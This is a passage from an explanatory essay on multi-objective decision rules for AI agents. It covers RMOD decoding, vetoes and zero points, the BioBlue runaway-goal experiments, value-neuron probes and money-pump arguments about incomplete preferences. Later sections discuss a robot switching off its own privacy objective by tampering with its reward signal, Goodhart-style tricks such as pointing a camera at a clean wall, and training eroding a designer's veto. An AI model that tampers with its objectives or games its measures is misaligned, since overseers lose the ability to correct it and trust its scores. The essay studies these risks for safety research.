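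At each step, RMOD looks for a way of continuing the text, π, that solves

max over π, min over w: λ Σ_g w_g V_g(x, y; π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the text so far, and the weights w are at least zero and add up to 1. An imagined opponent chooses the weights to make the weighted sum of the values as low as possible. That minimum equals the lowest of the values, so the first term is maximin. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from those of the reference model, and λ sets how much the values count relative to this distance.

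An exact solution would take too long, so RMOD approximates it:

1. The reference model writes K possible continuations, each B tokens long.
2. The value functions score every continuation on every objective.
3. The program starts with equal weights and repeatedly shifts weight towards the objectives that are doing badly.
4. It adds the continuation with the highest weighted sum to the text, then returns to the first step.

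RMOD's final choice can differ from that of maximin. Suppose three equally likely continuations have values of (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 2) for helpfulness and harmlessness. The weights stay equal because the values are symmetrical, so the weighted sums are 2.5, 2.5 and 2. RMOD picks one of the first two, whereas maximin would pick the third because its lowest value is 2 rather than 0. The exact formula allows a lottery between the first two, averaging (2.5, 2.5), but a reader sees only one of them. As with the low-resolution camera, a weighted sum can't select an option in a dent in the Pareto front. A later continuation may make up for the neglected objective.

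Son and colleagues used Gemma 2, a model with about two billion parameters, as the reference model. One dataset tested helpfulness and harmlessness, a second had five objectives, and a third had up to ten, including autonomy, compassion and the right to life. In the main test with two objectives, K and B were both 16 and λ was 0.5. A method's worst-case win rate is the share of prompts on which the lowest reward for its response is higher than the lowest reward for the reference model's response. RMOD beat other methods on this measure by up to 20%.

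The differences were smaller when GPT-4o judged the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. RMOD won 59.1% of comparisons with the reference model, against 57.6% for the same decoding method with equal weights and 54.6% for a model trained on both rewards with GRPO. If this comparison used 1,024 prompts, as the main test did, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is as large as RMOD's lead over equal weights.

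RMOD outperformed equal weights as the number of objectives increased to ten, but both methods got worse. It took 3.28 seconds to produce 100 tokens, about ten times as long as the reference model but only slightly longer than decoding with fixed weights. Son and colleagues also trained an ordinary model to imitate RMOD's responses. This model won 57.9% of comparisons and ran at the reference model's speed, but it had no value functions, so a developer could not inspect or change the values behind its choices.

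### Giving a text model a zero point

Of these methods, RMOD comes closest to supporting a veto, because its value functions make separate forecasts before it chooses. But the forecasts assume that the reference model will write the rest of the response, when RMOD or a veto will guide the later choices. A harmless introduction may get a poor score because the reference model would often follow it with dangerous instructions that a veto would block. Here too, adding a veto means retraining the value functions.

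The ordinary reward models behind these forecasts also have arbitrary zeros, so a developer might measure each continuation against a default response rather than against zero. A text model can't wait quite as the household robot can, but its default could be to write nothing, decline to answer or ask a question.

A refusal makes a poor zero point for harmlessness, though, because a strict veto would then forbid most useful answers. Even a recipe for roast chicken may score 2.9 against 3 for a refusal, since it involves a hot oven and a sharp knife. A fixed boundary for harm, such as Safe RLHF's, works better because it lets the model write anything safe enough. For helpfulness, a refusal is a reasonable zero point. With these zero points, a refusal passes both tests in ordinary conversations, since it is safe and its helpfulness equals the zero point. It may fail the safety test if someone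 asks how to help a choking child.

The length of each continuation also affects how early the veto can act. If it acts only when the response is half finished, the user may already have read the dangerous half. Checking complete responses avoids this but takes longer. Son and colleagues note that RMOD can also choose among complete responses. They cite a method by Chehade and colleagues that lets users set constraints while a model writes. A developer could set a fixed harm limit, discard every response above it and rank the others by helpfulness, with the model refusing if none remained.

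For an agent that uses tools, the natural unit to score is a tool call, such as a command to send an email or delete a file. The agent can write out the call, have the value functions score it, and run it only if it passes. But these functions must predict the call's effects outside the conversation. A reward model trained only on people's opinions of text may give a high score to a neatly written command that deletes the wrong folder. It also needs training data on the outcomes of similar calls, perhaps from a simulator.

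Doing nothing can also become dangerous halfway through a task, as it is for the self-driving car. Suppose an agent is rebooking a family's holiday and has cancelled the old flight but not yet bought a new one. Almost any new flight would pass the veto if the agent compared it with stopping now, which would leave the family without a flight. The agent would do better to evaluate the whole plan before cancelling and, if something goes wrong, to also consider restoring the booking or asking the family.

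### Balancing two goals for a hundred steps

Language models can lose track of a goal even when they see a separate reward for it at every step. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small commercial models from 2024, on four simple simulations. Each model ran each simulation ten times, for 100 steps per run.

Two of the simulations involved *homeostasis*, keeping a quantity near a target as a body does with its temperature. The model chose how much of a resource to consume, and the level also changed slightly at random. A level that was too high was as bad as one that was too low, but the model could not lower it, so the right response to a high level was to consume nothing and wait. Both models usually managed one level but often failed with two, even though the levels were independent.

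In one run, GPT-4o mini began consuming more and more of the second resource at step 31, first 15 units, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at once. The second level ended 10,978 units above its target of 100, while the first ended only 3 above. In another run, the same model balanced both levels for about 40 steps, then kept consuming the second resource until its level was more than 200 above the target.

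Another simulation had two goals without upper limits, but each additional unit collected for a goal earned less than the one before. The model could collect ten units per step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided them fairly evenly at first, then put all ten into the first goal from step 11 on, ending with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped considerably but did not prevent every failure. Even with that hint, GPT-4o mini ended one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

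In the remaining simulation, the models harvested a food supply that regrew more slowly when they took too much. Neither model failed completely, but one harvested too much and the other too little.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose published the individual runs but do not give failure rates. They wanted to show the patterns of failure, not to rank the models. The examples show that such failures happen, but not how often, or whether larger or more recent models behave the same way.

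The non-negativity rule would have stopped the runaway consumption by vetoing each extra unit above the target, since each is a loss on that objective relative to consuming nothing. The rule would not have helped Claude 3.5 Haiku with the unlimited goals, because putting all ten units into one goal is a gain on that goal and no loss on the other, relative to collecting nothing. Avoiding that failure takes a rule that favours evenly spread gains, such as SFELLA. If the rewards were logarithmic, a unit for the neglected goal would have been worth about seven times as much as one for the favoured goal by the end.

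Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that developers may encourage such behaviour by adding up rewards in training, because a weighted sum is often highest when an agent concentrates on one goal. They cite an early Anthropic assistant trained on a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. They recommend rewards that flatten out as a goal is met.

The models may instead have copied their own recent answers. After choosing (10, 0) several times, a language model may find the same answer more probable simply because it already appears in the message history. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider this explanation, and say the models did not strictly need that history for these tasks. Researchers could therefore repeat the simulations without it. If the runaway behaviour disappeared, repetition would probably be the cause, and combining rewards differently in training might not help.

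Either way, a separate program would have to read the language model's estimates of how an action would affect each goal and, if necessary, block the action. Asking the model for these estimates isn't enough, because these models received the correct rewards for both goals in words and numbers after every step and still acted against them.

### Reading values inside the network

A developer might not need to train large value networks if a language model already contains the necessary forecasts. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such forecasts in several open models. They used TD learning to train a *probe*, a small network that reads the language model's internal activity and predicts whether the finished answer will be correct. The final reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

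The probe worked almost as well when restricted to less than 1% of the neurons in a layer. Xu and colleagues call these neurons *value neurons*, and found them in models from several developers and on tests of mathematics, science questions, coding and following instructions. They also found neurons that tracked prediction errors during reasoning. In one example, their activity peaked when the model found a crucial step, and in another it dropped when the model made a logical mistake.

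To test whether a 7-billion-parameter model depended on its value neurons, Xu and colleagues switched off the top 1% of them in one layer at a time. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. In a further test on one layer, reasoning got worse but recall of facts hardly changed.

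These results don't show that the model uses the forecasts to choose its words. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and note that some value neurons may just be neurons with unusually strong activity. Switching off such neurons could make any network fail. In one layer, switching off neurons picked by a general measure of importance also reduced the score, to 48.2%.

The probes predict only task success. To get a value vector, a developer would also have to train probes on safety and privacy outcomes, using labelled examples of both. The developer could then look for conflicts between the values by searching for plans that score high on one probe and low on another, much as Byrnes proposed for brain-like agents. But a probe can detect only what the language model represents. If the model does not represent the fact that a video server is public, no probe on its activity will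 predict the loss of privacy.

Probes would need little compute and could score a tool call before the agent carries it out. They would still need a zero point, but their accuracy is a more serious problem. Xu and colleagues' probes, applied after the model had finished writing, ranked a successful response above a failed one at least 80% of the time in most cases. A veto needs forecasts made before the model starts writing, and these were less accurate.

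## Whether an agent would keep several value functions

A capable agent might not keep the several value functions and the veto that its designer gave it. According to an old argument in economics and philosophy, an agent with this design can end up worse off by its own standards. If so, it has a reason to merge its value functions into one, which would remove the veto.

### Options without a ranking

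The household robot's three value functions rate clearing the stairs (B) at (4, 1, 0), and locking the medicine cabinet and drawing the blinds (E) at (1, 2, 1). If the robot switches options only when no value function rates the new one lower, it won't swap B for E or E for B. But it isn't indifferent between them, because if they were equally good, it would prefer a slightly better version of B, at (4.1, 1, 0), to E, and it still won't swap E for that. Preferences are *incomplete* when an agent neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good.

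No single utility function can represent these preferences. The robot prefers B to loading the dishwasher (C), which is worth (3, 0, 0), and has no preference between E and either B or C. If "no preference" meant equal utility, E would have the same utility as both B and C, so B and C would be equal, yet the robot prefers B. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, call such preferences *strongly incomplete*.

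A theorem that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok published in 2004 shows that incomplete preferences have the structure of a veto, as long as they are orderly in other ways. Let p and q be lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, and write p ≽ q if the agent finds p at least as good as q. Suppose that every lottery is at least as good as itself, and that ≽ is transitive, satisfies independence and is continuous. Continuity here means that if a series of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each lottery in the first series is at least as good as its partner in the second, then p ≽ q. These conditions hold if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

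p ≽ q exactly when Σₓ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σₓ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

The agent finds p at least as good as q only if p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every function in the set. If the set contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility theory. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, obtains a related result for agents whose probabilities may also be indeterminate.

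We can't tell from an agent's choices which value functions it stores. If U contains a task function and a privacy function, adding 0.3 times task plus 0.7 times privacy doesn't change any comparison, because an option that is at least as good on both is also at least as good on their weighted sum.

### A money pump with three options

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with an academic who prefers the first of three jobs to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A dean offers the jobs in turn and charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the academic has the original job again and has lost $60. Philosophers call this a money pump.

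A similar argument against incomplete preferences needs only B, E and C. The robot is about to clear the stairs (B). Someone offers it E instead, then offers it C instead of E. The robot has no preference in either case, so it may accept both swaps. It then loads the dishwasher, although it could have kept B, which is better for the task and safety and no worse for privacy. The case against the robot's preferences has five premises:

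1. The robot prefers B to C and has no preference between E and either of them.
2. An agent with no preference between two options may reasonably choose either.
3. Whether a choice is reasonable depends only on what the agent can still get, not on what it has passed up.
4. The robot knows in advance which offers are coming, and its preferences stay the same.
5. Reasonable preferences don't permit an agent to end up with something worse than it could have kept for free.

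The conclusion is that reasonable preferences have no such gaps. Gustafsson calls the premise about past options *Decision-Tree Separability*. He requires the agent to know the offers in advance because even a rational agent can lose to someone who knows more.

The academic's preferences favour each swap, whereas the robot's only permit it. A robot that declines an offer loses nothing, so the argument shows only that incomplete preferences allow a bad result. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, adds that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. He also distinguishes the claim that rational agents must satisfy an axiom from the claim that advanced AI systems will in fact satisfy it.

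### Remembering what it passed up

Wentworth had earlier defended incomplete preferences by proposing a policy of accepting a swap only for something strictly better. A robot that starts with B then keeps B and avoids the loss. But if it starts with C, it refuses E, so it never gets the chance to swap E for B and misses a gain.

Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist shutdown, proposes a policy that avoids both faults. The agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the money pump, the robot may swap B for E, but it must then refuse C. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, he extends this to future options and calls the result the *Caprice Rule*. The agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result at least as good on every objective and better on one. It chooses arbitrarily among the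 remaining sequences. A robot that starts with C and knows both offers therefore accepts at least the first swap, because staying with C would be worse than going on to B. It may end with either E or B, since neither is better than the other on every objective.

This policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, since the robot's response to C now depends on whether it once had B. One commenter objected that the rule completes the agent's preferences over time, because once the robot has swapped B for E, it acts as if it ranked E above C. Thornley replied that the agent would complete its preferences only after facing a wide enough range of choices, which might take very long or never happen. He also pointed out that the robot uses memory only to break ties. An agent with cyclic preferences that stuck to a plan would eventually have to choose an option it strictly disprefers, which the robot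 never does.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a formal version of this defence. It builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which argues that rational preferences can be incomplete and need not be transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference. Petersen distinguishes an agent whose preferences never force it into a sure loss from one that also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it. He proves that agents with the preferences Bradley describes can meet the stronger standard, even under uncertainty, by ruling out any acceptable plan that another acceptable plan previously beat.

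Wentworth objected in the comments that such an agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compared the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. Wentworth answered that the agent's behavior after it has chosen a plan is what matters if people want to be able to correct it.

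Petersen also considers an agent that discovers options it had never thought of. Its past choices can then force it to favour one of two unranked options, but he proves that this effect is limited. The proof assumes that if X can be ranked against Y, and Y against Z, then X can be ranked against Z. The household robot doesn't meet this condition, because it can rank both C and E against waiting but can't rank C against E. The limit therefore doesn't apply to an agent that compares value vectors in this way.

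### An agreement to stop vetoing

Suppose the robot receives one offer each morning, worth either (5, −1) or (−1, 5) on task and privacy with equal probability. A veto blocks both kinds of offer. Unlike in the example of the study and the letters, the robot can't be sure of a gain on each objective by accepting both, because it doesn't know which offer will come next. It can still compare policies by their average result per morning.

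| Policy | Average (task, privacy) |
|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | (0, 0) |
| Accept only (5, −1) | (2.5, −0.5) |
| Accept only (−1, 5) | (−0.5, 2.5) |
| Accept both offers | (2, 2) |

Before the first offer arrives, both value functions predict a gain of 2 from accepting every offer. If the robot applies the non-negativity rule to its choice of policy, the rule therefore permits the robot to replace it with a policy of accepting everything. A robot that maximised a weighted sum of the two value functions would follow the same policy for any task weight between 1/6 and 5/6.

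Wentworth and Lorell make this argument with pizza. Each of them can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is Lorell's favourite of the three toppings and Wentworth's least favourite. If they have mushroom, Wentworth vetoes anchovy. If they have anchovy, Lorell vetoes pepperoni. These vetoes can stop them from getting from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, which would benefit them both, so they agree to give up both vetoes before any offers arrive.

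The agreement may be unfair if one kind of offer is more common, so they decide at random whether to drop each veto. They set the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, and the only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. The same method works for the robot. If 90% of its offers are worth (5, −1), accepting everything averages (4.4, −0.4), which the privacy function would veto. If it accepts only half of those offers and all the others, it averages (2.15, 0.05), which is a gain on both objectives.

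Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. As long as the preferences have such a gap, some agreement improves on them, and preferences without such gaps fit a utility function. For value vectors, that function can be a weighted sum, because a robot that can choose among its policies at random can reach every undominated average value vector by maximizing some weighted sum.

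### What the agreement needs

The agreement has to be binding, because when an offer worth (5, −1) arrives, the privacy function still predicts a loss, and a robot that had kept the veto would refuse. A program only has to change its decision rule to make the agreement binding, while two people may need a contract. A commenter argued that contracts can be expensive and that bargaining between rational parties sometimes fails. That objection is stronger for people, who can hide what they want, than for value functions whose outputs the same program can read.

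The parties must also agree on how likely each offer is, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. A robot with a single world-model meets this condition more easily than two people do, unless it trained each value function on a different assumption about later behaviour.

Some losses rule out any later gain. Another commenter imagined an agreement that required one person to die now so that a later trade could bring him back. No such trade will ever come, so he has no reason to sign. Likewise, an agreement doesn't increase the value of the privacy function if the first breach of privacy rules out every later offer that would improve privacy.

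The average also leaves out the fact that accepting the offer makes one objective worse every morning. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson discuss *Statewise Maximality*, a principle that would let the robot refuse. It says that an agent needn't rank a gamble below an alternative if the gamble is certain not to give an outcome the agent ranks below the alternative's. Refusing always gives (0, 0), which the robot doesn't rank below either (5, −1) or (−1, 5). This defence is weaker against the pizza agreement, which improves the overall chances without making anchovy more likely. It is also weaker when the family cares about totals over many mornings, because the chance that either total is below zero is about 2% after ten accepted offers and about 0.3% after twenty.

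Thornley's main reply is that a robot that foresees the offers doesn't need the agreement. It can see that accepting both beats refusing both, so the Caprice Rule already leads it away from refusing. A robot that doesn't foresee them has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that an agent may look ahead without knowing which trades it will get. Thornley then extended the rule to uncertain offers by having the agent compare lotteries, as in the table.

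This reply may preserve incomplete preferences, but not the veto. The Caprice Rule also permits the robot to accept only the offers worth (5, −1), because no other policy in the table dominates that policy's average of (2.5, −0.5). The family would then lose privacy on average. To prevent this, a designer has to keep a zero point as well, and if it applies to whole policies, the robot accepts both offers. Only a veto on each separate action prevents every expected loss, and in this example the family gives up an average of two points per objective each morning as a result.

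Wentworth and Lorell admit that their simplest model is odd, because the parties ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign. They suggest that the model may fit a system whose preferences a designer or a training process shapes in advance. Training might therefore weaken a veto without the agent deciding to weaken it. If a robot is rewarded for both task and privacy, and training favours policies with high averages on both, then training will favour accepting both offers. A designer who wants the veto to last would have to enforce it outside the part of the robot that training can change.

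### Switching off an objective

Smith and colleagues warn that an agent whose values conflict strongly might have an incentive to modify or eliminate some of them to get more reward overall. A strict veto could increase this incentive, because in the simple model where a random action is equally likely to help or hurt each objective, removing one objective doubles the share of actions that pass.

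Suppose the robot considers switching off its privacy objective and then going through every room with the video on (D), which scores (6, 3, −5). Without the privacy score of −5, D passes the veto and totals 9, more than any option the robot could otherwise choose. Whether the robot would choose this plan depends on what its privacy function predicts. If the function predicts the family's actual privacy, it still predicts a loss of 5 and blocks the whole plan, including the step of switching off the privacy objective. The robot then has no reason to tamper, because it evaluates the change by its current goals.

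But ordinary training teaches a value function to predict the reward signal. The robot expects a privacy reward of −2 if it waits and 0 if the signal is switched off, so switching it off looks like a gain of 2 points over waiting. The plan then scores (6, 3, 2), which means the privacy function rates its own removal above waiting. A robot could learn to predict the 0 from a single period when the signal was broken.

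Smith and colleagues cite earlier work by Dewey, by Demski, and by Kumar and colleagues, but call the question unresolved. Their experiments don't help to settle it, because the agents in their grid worlds could only move and handle objects, not alter their objectives. A designer could keep the reward program where the robot can't alter it, and could exclude any experience collected while a reward signal was faulty, but neither precaution gives the robot an incentive to keep its objectives. The designer could add an objective against altering the others, but a robot that wrongly treats the reward signal as its goal might switch off that objective too.

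Thornley sees a related weakness in incomplete preferences. Agents often have a reason to protect their preferences, because different ones would lead them to choose options they now consider worse. Filling a gap in their preferences wouldn't do this. If the robot came to prefer B to E, it would choose B, which is no worse than E by its present standards, so it has no reason to keep the gap. Thornley suggests training agents to value their current pattern of preferences, but says he wouldn't want to rely on it.

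### Many objectives and Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A robot trained only to minimize the number of dirty spots its camera detects may learn to point the camera at a clean wall. Smith and colleagues argue that having several objectives can limit such behaviour because each one discourages extreme pursuit of the others. An agent that aimed only at human happiness might confine people to a comfortable "gilded cage", but a separate objective for autonomy would count against that plan. This works only if the measures don't all fail together and a rule stops any one of them from dominating.

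How much protection this gives depends on the rule. Suppose a trick raises the robot's task score by 10 without cleaning anything.

| Effect of the trick on the scores | Sum of all scores | Veto, then sum | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −1, 0) | Picks the trick over B and E | Picks B | Picks E |
| (10, 0, 0) | Picks the trick over B and E | Picks the trick over B and E | Picks E |

A veto stops the trick only if the harm lowers the score on another listed objective. Under maximin, the robot would prefer E to the trick whether or not it does, however large the false gain, because E raises the lowest score and the trick doesn't. For maximin to fail, the robot would need tricks that raise all three scores. If each score had an independent 10% chance of being open to a trick, the chance that all three were open would be one in a thousand. But if all three scores came from the same camera,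 one trick might be enough to raise them all.

Maximin is vulnerable to the opposite error, a score that is too low. If a faulty sensor reports that privacy is poor but improves slightly each time the robot draws the blinds, the robot may keep adjusting them and neglect everything else. Nor can any rule for combining scores protect a goal that was left off the list. Smith and colleagues concede that more objectives can make failures harder to identify, and that the number of ways the objectives can combine grows exponentially.

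They left a direct test of the Goodhart claim to future work. Experiments with ensembles of reward models provide indirect evidence. Coste and colleagues found that taking the lowest of several scores reduced overoptimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that language models still exploited errors that all the reward models shared. In both studies, the reward models all estimated the same objective. A direct test would give an agent several different objectives whose measures have known flaws, increase the optimisation pressure, and check whether the true results held up better than under a single combined measure.
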